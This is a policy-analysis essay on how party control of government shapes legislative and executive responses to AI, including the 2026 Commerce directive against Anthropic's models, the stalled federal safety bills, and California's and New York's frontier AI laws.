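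The score is crude because it counts provisions without weighing them. The Selective Service Amendments of 1969, a very short law that let the president set up a draft lottery, gets the maximum of 100%, while the law that created NASA gets 51%. Epstein and O'Halloran also found 25 laws that delegated nothing, whereas *How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies?* found some delegation in more than 99% of major laws from 1947 to 2016. The results probably differ because Epstein and O'Halloran worked from published summaries, while the later study searched the laws' texts and the agencies' own regulatory records. Either way, Congress nearly always delegates, and party control affects the terms.

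*Legislative Capacity & Administrative Power Under Divided Polarization* (Farhang, 2021) reviews several other studies with similar findings. John Huber and Charles Shipan found that US state legislatures write longer, more detailed laws under divided government. David Lewis found that when Congress creates an agency under divided government, it is more likely to limit the president's control over it, for instance by placing it outside the cabinet departments or giving its leaders fixed terms.

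Congress can also divide enforcement among several agencies, which makes it much harder for a hostile president to redirect. Farhang and Yaver (2016), in *Divided Government and the Fragmentation of American Law*, measured this fragmentation in significant regulatory laws from 1947 to 2008. Their index combines the number of officials and bodies that a law empowers, the number of separate agencies, and how often two or more of them have the same job. Divided government was strongly associated with more fragmentation, even after they controlled for other influences. So was uncertainty about whether the majority would keep its seats.

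Legislators who distrust the president can also let private citizens sue to enforce a law. Between 2003 and 2008, private lawsuits could enforce about 30% of the commands in major regulatory laws. Farhang finds that Congress writes laws enforced this way in more detail, partly because judges know less about the subject than agencies do and are harder for Congress to influence afterwards.

It is unclear whether any of this makes a law work worse. Overlapping agencies can contradict each other, and each can assume that another is dealing with a problem. But if one agency is negligent or too close to the industry, another can act as a backup. Farhang thinks the net effect is probably impossible to assess.

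A divided Congress doesn't always leave a president with weaker agencies. Boushey and McGrath (2015), in *The Gift of Gridlock*, argue that officials in US states use disagreement between the governor and legislature to pursue their own goals through rulemaking. An agency with broad existing powers can do a lot while the two can't agree on a law to stop it.

A party with unified control still has a reason to limit what it delegates to agencies, because its control will end. MacDonald and McGrath (2019) point out in *A Race for the Regs* that broad powers may later benefit the other party. One remedy is a statutory deadline that requires the agency to write its rules while the party that passed the law still controls the agency. For a new and dangerous technology, such a deadline could help or hurt, depending on whether the agency has the staff to meet it.

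Cowburn, Hurka and colleagues (2026), in *Divided We Legislate*, used language models to score the text of all 44,346 public laws that Congress passed from 1873 to 2025. Laws were more precise when congressional speeches showed more partisan conflict, which fits the earlier work. But among laws that Congress had to pass, more conflict went with vaguer text. Conflict in speeches isn't the same as divided government, though the two often go together. A hurried AI law after a serious attack would be closer to the must-pass group, so a divided Congress might write a vaguer law than it normally would.

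Party control also affects which bills legislators write. Craig (2023), in *Governing Through Gridlock*, analysed 165,000 bills from 13 state legislatures in seven sessions between 1881 and 1997. Legislators introduced as many bills under divided government as under unified government, but fewer of them concerned statewide policy and more concerned a particular town or district. These local bills are easier to pass and popular at home. If this pattern persists, a divided legislature will have fewer general AI bills ready when it needs one. The data stop in 1997, however, before most state politics became as partisan as it is today.

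### Who watches the executive

Whether a law works depends largely on how well an agency enforces it and whether legislators notice. Mayhew examined 31 investigations in which a congressional committee's charges of misbehaviour by the executive, or the executive's replies, made the front page of the *New York Times* on at least 20 days. These investigations were about as common under unified government as under divided government.

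Smith objected that these were the scandals Congress would find hardest to resist under any president. The test also needed to cover ordinary oversight, which later researchers studied. In *Divided We Quarrel* (2009), David Parker and Matthew Dull examined investigations of executive waste, fraud and abuse from 1947 to 2004 and found that divided government led to more and longer investigations in the House, but not in the Senate. Douglas Kriner and Liam Schwartz, in *Divided Government and Congressional Investigations* (2008), also found that investigations were more frequent and more intensive under divided government between 1953 and 2006. Mayhew's conclusion about investigations has held up less well than his conclusion about the number of laws.

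More investigations need not mean better supervision. A committee that wants to embarrass a president may spend months on a minor scandal and ignore a dull but failing agency. A president's own party may ask more useful questions in private, where nobody can count them. Elinson, who studied the impeachments of Bill Clinton and Donald Trump along with several attempts at major reform, argues that disagreements within each party explain more about Congress's resistance to presidents than unified or divided control does. A president may face real scrutiny from their own party if it is divided, and little from a divided opposition.

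From January 2027, Democratic committee chairs won't need Republican votes to investigate how agencies handle AI, even when they can't pass a law about it.

### Too few vetoes and too many

All of this evidence comes from one country, where the president, House and Senate must agree under unified or divided control. Andrew MacIntyre's *Institutions and Investors* (2001) compared countries that differed much more, looking at how four South-East Asian governments handled the financial crisis of 1997, when foreign money fled the region.

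Thailand had too many veto players in 1997. Prime Minister Chavalit Yongchaiyudh led a coalition of six parties, any of which could bring the government down. Early that year, officials wanted to deal with failing finance companies, but politicians in one coalition party had interests in some of them and resisted. The government suspended 16 companies in late June, days before it ran out of ways to defend its currency. In October it announced a fuel tax but withdrew it within days, and the finance minister resigned.

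Indonesia had one veto player, President Suharto. At first he reacted quickly. He floated the currency without a long fight to defend it and postponed expensive building projects, and investors approved. Then he revived some of the projects. In November 1997 his government closed 16 banks, including one that belonged to his son, who soon carried on the business through another bank. Nobody could stop Suharto from making a good decision or from undoing it. The rupiah traded at about 2,400 to the dollar before the crisis and had fallen past 10,000 by January 1998.

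Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, also faced few checks. His government restricted share trading in late August 1997 and lifted the restrictions about a week later.

The Philippines did better, with a president and two chambers that had to agree, much like the US. When its supreme court struck down a law deregulating oil prices in November 1997, Congress passed a replacement in about three months. MacIntyre concluded that the risk to investors is greatest when a government faces either many vetoes, because it can't change a failing policy, or hardly any, because investors can't rely on the new policy to last.

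Four countries are too few to establish a curve, and the Philippines had attracted less foreign lending before the crisis, so it had less to lose. Thailand also fits the theory poorly. The coalition that replaced Chavalit's in November had many parties too, yet in December it permanently closed 56 finance companies under pressure from the International Monetary Fund. MacIntyre also measured what frightened investors, which is only one part of whether a policy is good.

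The comparison is most useful for countries at the extremes. A British government with a large majority is closer to Malaysia's position than any American president is, while a fragile coalition is in a position like Thailand's. Under unified or divided control, the US stays near the middle as long as it needs a law. When a president acts alone under existing law, the US moves towards the Indonesian end. This happened in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models and let them return within three weeks.

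American unified governments can also undo each other's work. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets simple majorities in both chambers cancel a recent agency rule if the president signs, and it bars the agency from issuing a rule that is "substantially the same" without a new law. Presidents rarely agree to cancel their own agencies' rules, so the Act matters mainly when a new president takes office and the same party controls Congress. Congress had used it only once before 2017, then cancelled 16 rules in 2017 and 2018 under unified Republican control.

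### A rule that has to change every few months

A law might require developers to test new models for hacking ability and to add safeguards to any that score above a level set in the law. At the faster rate AISI estimated, the length of the tasks models can complete would grow about 34-fold in one two-year Congress, so someone would have to revise the test several times between elections.

Going a long time without amendment is therefore good for a duty to test but bad for the test itself. If Maltzman and Shipan are right, Congress is more likely to leave a statute alone when a unified government passed it, which would be harmful if the statute contained the score. Later Congresses would amend a divided government's law more often, but amendments every few years would still be far too slow for a test like this one.

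The agency therefore needs discretion, which is easier to get under unified control. A divided Congress may still grant it, since Epstein and O'Halloran expect legislators to delegate more on complex subjects, whoever is president. The kind of constraints Congress adds then matters most, because consultations, public hearings and approval by another agency delay every new version of the test, while reports to Congress and outside audits can come afterwards. The discretion score doesn't reflect this difference because it counts every kind of constraint equally.

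Fragmentation does the most damage when several agencies share the job of setting the test. If one agency sets the test, another inspects companies and courts hear lawsuits, the test can still change quickly, and a president who wants to stop enforcement has to overcome more than one body. This arrangement could give Congress most of the protection it wants from a hostile president. But companies would need to know which version of the test applied on the day they released a model, or private lawsuits would punish them for following the old one.

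Investigators could help by finding that a test no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones. An opposition-led House is more likely to investigate, although it may be more interested in assigning blame than in finding the right score. Under unified control, the agency might keep using a useless test for longer without anyone in Congress asking about it.

The Congressional Review Act is a particular danger to a rule like this because each major revision could count as a new rule, which Congress could cancel. The Act's ban on reissuing a rule that is substantially the same could then stop the agency from updating the test, even long after the politicians who cancelled it had lost interest. Congress could exempt revisions of the test from the Act, but a later unified government could remove the exemption.

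## How did Washington respond to AI jumps under unified control in 2025 and 2026?

Under unified Republican control, Washington took quick executive action on AI but passed very little legislation. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two newest models three days after they launched. Congress still hadn't passed a general AI safety law by 5 December 2026, at least 219 days after Claude Mythos Preview appeared. Unified control explains little of either result, because the department used a power it would also have had under divided government, and the safety bills faced a hostile president and disagreements within both parties.

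The table counts the days from each event to Washington's response. The ranges allow for any release date in April.

| Event | Response | Days | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023, a Texas pupil makes fake nude images of classmates with AI | Take It Down Act, signed 19 May 2025 | About 580 | Binding |
| April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview appears | Executive Order 14409, signed 2 June 2026 | 33 to 62 | Voluntary for AI companies |
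| 9 June 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launch | Commerce Department directive, 12 June 2026 | 3 | Binding for 18 days |
| Early September 2026, staff of AI companies warn of catastrophe | White House task force, by 9 October 2026 | About 30 | A risk report and plans for incident reporting |
| April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview appears | General AI safety law | None after 219 to 248 | None |

### One narrow law and a failed ban

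The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers bills on selected AI topics, shows it as the only one of these bills enacted by 3 August 2026. Counting from October 2023 understates how long Congress took to respond, since people had already been making fake sexual images with AI for years.

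The Take It Down Act had hardly any opponents. Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored it in the Senate, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. The Senate had passed an earlier version in December 2024, under divided government, but the House, which Republicans controlled both times, let it lapse. The switch to unified control may have helped the bill pass in 2025, but Melania Trump's public campaign for it is a simpler explanation.

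Republican leaders also wanted to stop states from regulating AI, but unified control was not enough to pass such a law. They put a moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Senator Ted Cruz's version would have denied federal AI money to states that had such laws. According to techyes' *Senate drops ai moratorium budget bill*, 37 state attorneys general and 17 governors wrote to Senate Majority Leader John Thune asking him to drop it. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, attacked it in the *Washington Post*. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

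The White House tried again that autumn to pass the moratorium, this time through the annual defence bill, and House Republican leaders backed the attempt. Thune doubted that it would work, saying "Both sides are kind of dug in" in the Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House*. Congress passed the defence bill in December without the moratorium. The bill did include what Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* calls "very limited guardrails" on military and intelligence uses of AI. Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws instead.

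The filibuster can't explain the 99–1 vote, because reconciliation had already removed it. Republicans disagreed among themselves about whether Washington should overrule the states.

### From a voluntary order to a worldwide withdrawal

In the first week of his second term, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, ending a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect developers' safety test results. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the scheme could have revealed the kind of risk the administration was reacting to by June 2026.

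Mythos Preview's skill at hacking changed the administration's approach. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework around it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, which was shortened after companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

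Officials can change the test without going back to Congress. But the order rules out any compulsory licence or approval before release, so a company could decline to take part.

Anthropic took part by giving the government a preview of its new model before release, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). On 9 June it launched Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5, which has weaker safeguards, for a more limited group.

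On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those inside the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Officials had heard that people could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

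The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

### Two accounts of the same letter

The letter gave no details of the danger. The fullest public defence came from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as described in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). According to Sacks, a company trusted by both sides had demonstrated a serious weakness, and Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model because it wanted to keep selling. On his account, the administration turned to export controls reluctantly, as a last resort. An unnamed official also said that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's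 *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

Anthropic said the weakness was narrow and minor, arguing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could do the same things. Officials, Britain's AISI and outside testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards before launch, and nobody had found a general way past them. Anthropic admitted that no developer's safeguards are perfect, but argued that if one narrow flaw justified a recall, no frontier company could release anything.

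The government never published its evidence, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. In explaining its reversal, Commerce cited a new risk assessment and Anthropic's promises to report security problems, disclose malicious use and agree on release procedures for future models, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Anthropic may have agreed to deal with a real danger, or the government may have needed a way to drop a weak case without embarrassment.

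The two sides were already fighting in court. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute about military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June directive. Spite is therefore a plausible motive, but that doesn't prove the weakness was harmless.

### Was it a good measure?

The directive's legal basis was plausible but novel. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip makers about sales to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology and on a rule about goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China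 and Russia.

The main legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The customer sends requests and receives answers, while the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) stay on the company's servers. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the Republican House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. The bill was still pending in June, so a party with unified control had left its own administration with weak legal authority to restrict remote access.

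Commerce could respond, as Rozenshtein suggests, that a model's output itself counts as controlled technology if it helps someone build a cyberweapon. It could also argue that foreign rivals can copy a model by training their own on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the rules don't treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner as an export, even though an expert could work backwards from it to the source code. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

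The directive was also imprecise. Lutnick relied on a rule about hostile intelligence services to restrict every foreign national, including citizens of close allies. The directive covered only Anthropic, which said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same things. If the danger was as serious as Sacks said, Commerce left much of it in place. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that such letters are familiar but that this one was unprecedented in breadth.

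The directive affected many people besides those the government feared. Hundreds of millions of people lost a commercial Anthropic model without warning. CEPA, a think tank, argues that the directive hurt defenders as well as attackers, because some of these users were security staff who used the models to find and fix flaws. The European Union lost access to Mythos days after negotiating it. A week earlier, Trump had ordered agencies to make sure that no company could switch off an AI system that American forces depend on. Washington had now cut off its allies in a similar way, and a French presidential candidate warned that a country relying on foreign technology can be "unplugged overnight".

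The directive's best feature was its quick reversal. A bad rule does about an eighth as much damage in 18 days as it would in 20 weeks. But companies now know they can lose a product overnight, and Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls. Chatham House thinks this volatility harms both security and investment.

It is not known whether the directive prevented any attack. By the earlier formula, acting within days could have been right if the hazard was serious, because the error was easy to correct. By the same formula, there was little justification for keeping the evidence secret or for applying the directive to allied governments and Anthropic's own engineers, because neither saved much time.

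### Rules that nobody can read

The directive made the voluntary framework look less voluntary. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It called this a short-term step while officials worked out a repeatable process for future models. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the June directive was the compulsory approval system that Trump's order had ruled out ten days earlier, with even less process.

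The framework was due on 1 August, but the public hasn't seen it. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a hacking test could teach attackers and help companies train their models to pass it. But the government could keep the test secret and still publish who decides, how long a review takes and how a company can appeal. Unless those rules are public, a company can't tell whether the government treats it the same as its rivals, and Congress can't easily check.

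### September's warnings and three bills

In early September, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that the companies' products could threaten human survival. Within days, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google were also calling for a slower AI race, according to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026).

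Trump rejected all of it. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and said that whoever wins AI wins, meaning the race with China. He also argued that new laws were unnecessary. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes his post: "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" The June directive is evidence that the government can act quickly, but much weaker evidence that it has the legal authority he described.

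Speaker Mike Johnson, who largely controls what the House votes on, agreed with Trump in milder language. He thought the companies' fears were overstated and said they could slow down on their own if they wanted to. He argued that the US would lose its lead over China under a moratorium and that Congress might rush into rules it didn't understand. He proposed a meeting between Trump, congressional leaders and the companies.

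Thune was more open to legislation. He was working with Klobuchar on a narrow bill that he called the right approach, though he wasn't sure it would gain support. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, went further. He welcomed the administration's informal testing but wanted a law to guarantee it would continue. Thom Tillis, who had cast the only vote to keep the moratorium in 2025, rejected Trump's talk of a hoax but wanted the industry to write the first rules.

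Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but disagreed widely about how to respond. A month before the warnings, Axios had criticized them in *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) for offering almost no guidance on AI. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who caucuses with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a special committee with the power to demand documents. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, insisted on independent testing and opposed any weak federal law that would override state laws.

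Three bipartisan bills had the most support.

| Bill | Main content | Main obstacle | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan (House) | Large developers publish safety frameworks; no state laws on AI development for three years | Some Democrats and safety groups oppose the limit on states | Introduced, no floor vote |
| Hawley–Blumenthal (Senate) | The Energy Department tests advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control | Leaders don't schedule a vote | Introduced, no floor vote |
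| Thune–Klobuchar (Senate) | Companies test for catastrophic risks and report them | Negotiators can't agree on the text | Not introduced |

The bills also differ on who should oversee AI safety. Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor of the House bill, wanted the Commerce Department, not the national security agencies Trump had chosen, to handle it in public view. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal preferred the Energy Department. A fourth bill, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require a "kill switch" in powerful models.

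The Thune–Klobuchar bill had the best chance because Thune led the Senate. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that it might appear the following week. It had nearly appeared before, but a dispute with Anthropic held it up in July, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*. Anthropic wanted companies to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (Whitford, 2026) reported that Klobuchar promised on 30 July to advance the bill "immediately" after the August recess.

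Sixty-one days later the talks had stopped. Cruz, who was also negotiating, told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that there was still no bipartisan agreement. The earliest chance for a committee vote was now the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress.

Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, citing recent attacks by AI agents, but didn't get one before the election. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent for a kill switch that companies would control. Under that procedure, the Senate can pass a bill quickly unless a single senator objects. Kennedy thought a broader AI law would be "impossible" before the election, and probably in the lame-duck session after it, according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

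The White House took small preparatory steps, none of which limited what a model could do. By 9 October, less than four weeks after Trump's "hoax" post, it had announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the force commissioned a study of AI risks at its first meeting and assigned an official to set up incident reporting.

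### How much does unified control explain?

The president's opposition best explains the missing law. Basu points out that any serious bill would have had to survive a presidential veto. Under unified control a president can also stop bills much earlier, because leaders of his party don't want to embarrass him. In the summer of 2026 Cruz was considering a committee vote on a package of other AI bills, covering children's safety and copyright. According to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, he was likely to wait for the administration's approval first. This fits the worked example in which a lax president and a lax majority leave the law unchanged.

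Republicans were not united. Thune, Cruz, Hawley, Kennedy, Obernolte and Moran all worked on some kind of AI safety bill. As Senate majority leader, Thune could have scheduled his own bill, but it stalled before it was ready to schedule. Agenda control therefore explains more about the House, where Speaker Johnson sent members home for six weeks.

The need for 60 votes helps explain why. Thune and Cruz needed Democrats, who distrusted any bill that might go easy on companies or restrict states. If a simple majority had been enough, Republicans could have passed a law alone, but the 99–1 vote on the moratorium suggests they might not have agreed on one.

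The election calendar only partly explains why Congress did not act. The warnings came eight weeks before election day, which left little time. But in 2008 Congress passed the bank rescue 32 days before a presidential election, because falling markets made delay dangerous for both parties. Delay carried no such danger for either party in 2026. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Yet in another poll, cited in the same writers' *Was this the AI election?* (2026), fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres as the issue that would decide their vote. Legislators could therefore expect to lose few votes by doing nothing.

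A comparison with 2023 and 2024 suggests that party control wasn't decisive. Under divided government in those years, Thune and Klobuchar got a similar bill through committee, which is further than they got under unified control in 2026. That bill didn't become law, though, and a committee vote is a modest achievement. The later bill was probably harder to agree on because more money and danger were involved.

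Unified control can't explain why the government responded differently in June and September 2026, because the same party held the same offices both times. In June the government acted against one company within three days, when officials had a specific complaint and a legal tool they were willing to stretch. It did almost nothing binding in September, although the warnings were much broader and the industry was asking for rules. Officials' fears were general by then, and the president didn't believe in the danger.

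Unified control probably affected what happened afterwards. A Democratic committee chair would have had strong reason to demand Lutnick's evidence in June and the unpublished framework in August. Republican chairs had less reason to press their own administration, though some, like Hawley, were investigating AI companies.

### What will change in January 2027?

Forecasters agree most about oversight. Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* predicted in April 2026 that Democratic control would bring subpoenas and investigations first, while Senate procedure, lobbying and the veto would limit new laws. Casar has promised to call AI company heads before Congress. Lieu has privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, and Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a joint committee of both chambers, modelled on the one that oversaw nuclear technology from 1946. Three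 House members, representing both parties, are starting a caucus on AI safety, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

The day after the election, Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Basu had written in September that consensus was almost unimaginable, probably until early 2029, whoever won Congress. Both could be right if legislation became much more likely but remained unlikely.

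A narrow bill has the best chance of getting enough votes. Thune, Cruz, Hawley and Kennedy have each worked on an AI safety bill, and their four votes would be about enough to end a filibuster. But they don't support the same bill, and all four might oppose a Democratic one. Congress probably couldn't override a veto without a serious incident or a sharp change in Republican opinion. Testing and reporting rules like those in the Thune–Klobuchar bill seem the most likely to pass, because they would require the least from companies and resemble what the administration already does informally.

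Democrats may also struggle to agree among themselves. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect pressure to deliver results to divide a diverse Democratic majority. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence may see a reporting law as a waste of their best chance, while members from competitive districts may see a ban as a threat to jobs. The June directive also gave Democrats a new reason not to trust this administration with the power to block models. They would probably insist on published criteria and court review, which Trump has little reason to accept.

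Must-pass bills offer a way around some of these obstacles. Republicans tried to attach their moratorium to a budget bill and a defence bill, and Democrats can try the same with testing rules. Trump would then have to veto the whole bill to block the rules, which he might do. The moratorium's failure also shows that attaching a provision to a must-pass bill isn't enough to pass it if most senators dislike it.

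Republicans have until 3 January to pass a bill of their own. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, reported in October that some Democrats feared a rushed Republican bill. Such a bill would still need Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats now have a reason to wait because they will set the agenda within weeks.

The executive's powers will barely change. Commerce can send another letter like the one of 12 June on the first day of the new Congress, as quickly as before. Congress could vote to limit that power or give it a firmer legal basis, but Trump could veto either bill. The most likely difference is that Lutnick would have to explain the next letter to a hostile committee.

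## How fast did other governments respond, and did party control explain it?

Party control doesn't explain which other governments wrote AI rules quickly. The European Union, where no party controls lawmaking, and South Korea, where the opposition held the legislature, both passed general AI laws sooner than California or New York. Britain, where one party has had a majority throughout, had not published a bill by the end of 2025. Studies of US states find at most a modest role for party control, and they mainly measure whether AI bills pass, not how long they take.

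### Nine measures and their dates

Because general AI laws rarely respond to a single event, the table counts from 30 November 2022 for these laws, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and many politicians first saw what such models could do. The two laws against fake sexual images each followed a scandal, so they have their own starting dates. The table describes control in the EU as "shared" because the Commission proposes laws, and the elected Parliament and a Council of national ministers must both approve them.

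| Measure | Control | Trigger | Days to proposal | Days to becoming law | Days to taking effect | A point on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Shared | ChatGPT | 196 | 561 | 976 | No fines possible until day 1,341 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Divided | ChatGPT | About 550 | 783 | 1,149 | Very small fines, suspended at first |
| California, SB 1047 | Unified | ChatGPT | 434 | Vetoed on day 669 | Never | Covered only the largest models |
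| California, SB 53 | Unified | ChatGPT | 769 | 1,034 | 1,128 | No independent audits |
| New York, RAISE Act | Unified | ChatGPT | About 825 | 1,115 | 1,493 | Rewritten before taking effect |
| UK, frontier AI bill | Unified | ChatGPT | None by day 1,127 | None | None | Nothing to judge |
| South Korea, fake sexual images | Divided | Late August 2024 | Under 30 | About 50 | About 50 | Extended an existing offence |
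| EU, "nudification" ban | Shared | Early January 2026 | About 70 | About 205 | About 335 | Passed along with a delay to other safety duties |
| China, generative AI measures | One-party state | ChatGPT | 132 | 225 | 258 | Mostly about content |

Leaving out China and the two image laws, the two governments without unified control were the first and second to adopt a general AI law. If the order of the five governments were random, that would happen one time in ten. The result would have been different if California's governor had signed SB 1047, which would have given the state its law on day 669, more than three months before South Korea.

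The cases are also not a fair sample. The US Congress passed no general AI safety law under divided government in 2023 and 2024 or under unified government since, so it belongs at the bottom of both groups. The days in the last column also partly reflect how long governments chose to give companies to prepare, which was a year in South Korea and 94 days in California.

### A veto from the same party

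Democrats held California's governorship and more than two-thirds of both legislative chambers while the legislature considered SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and exposed them to liability. According to Bustamante, a legal reporter, the state Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May. Wiener then dropped a proposed new regulator and a penalty for perjury from the bill on the industry's advice, and the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 in August.

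Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a rule aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, had fought the bill.

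Legislators could have overridden the governor's veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The Senate's final vote of 30 to 9 would have been enough, but the Assembly's 48 votes were six short. California's legislature hasn't overridden a veto since around 1980.

Newsom signed a second Wiener bill, SB 53, exactly one year after the veto. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) dates its introduction to 7 January 2025, when it was a smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the main rules for developers on 8 July, after an expert group that Newsom had convened published its final report. Newsom signed those rules 83 days after Wiener added them. The Senate had passed the smaller version 37–0 and accepted the final one 29–8.

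Legislators rushed the last stage. They amended the bill on 5 September, held a committee hearing on the 11th and finished voting on the 13th, suspending several procedural rules. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) warned in its analysis for the hearing that some groups might not have had time to update their positions on the new text.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. To reduce opposition, legislators removed independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million.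 Anthropic supported the bill, but two technology industry groups still opposed it.

Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it would miss small, specialised models that could be dangerous, and SB 53 seems to miss them just as easily. It still applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall only on very large companies. The two bills differ most in the burden they put on developers, which suggests that the burden had mattered at least as much as the threshold. But SB 53 is a disclosure law with narrower aims than SB 1047, so it is also less likely to give anyone false confidence.

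Two of the cuts could matter after a capability jump. An earlier version let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covers. Now a state department sends the legislature recommendations once a year, and only a new act can change the definitions. Legislators also narrowed the incidents that companies must report. Stolen model weights and loss of control now count only if someone is killed or injured, though there is a separate category for models that deceive their developers. If an AI agent broke into another company's network and hurt nobody, its developer probably wouldn't have to report it.

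During the extra year, experts wrote a public report that became the basis for SB 53. The law also requires much less of companies than SB 1047 would have. Whether that is better depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe was in the meantime, and the fact that none happened doesn't settle the question.

### New York signs first and rewrites later

New York's Democrats also held the governorship and both chambers when they passed the RAISE Act. The Senate approved it on 12 June 2025, after the Assembly had passed it, according to *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul's signature* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it 190 days later, on 19 December. Long waits are common in New York, where the legislature passes many bills in June and sends them to the governor over the rest of the year, but Hochul also used the time to bargain.

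In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed only after legislators agreed to amend the law in 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments, made in March, cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. They also replaced the computing threshold for the largest developers with California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

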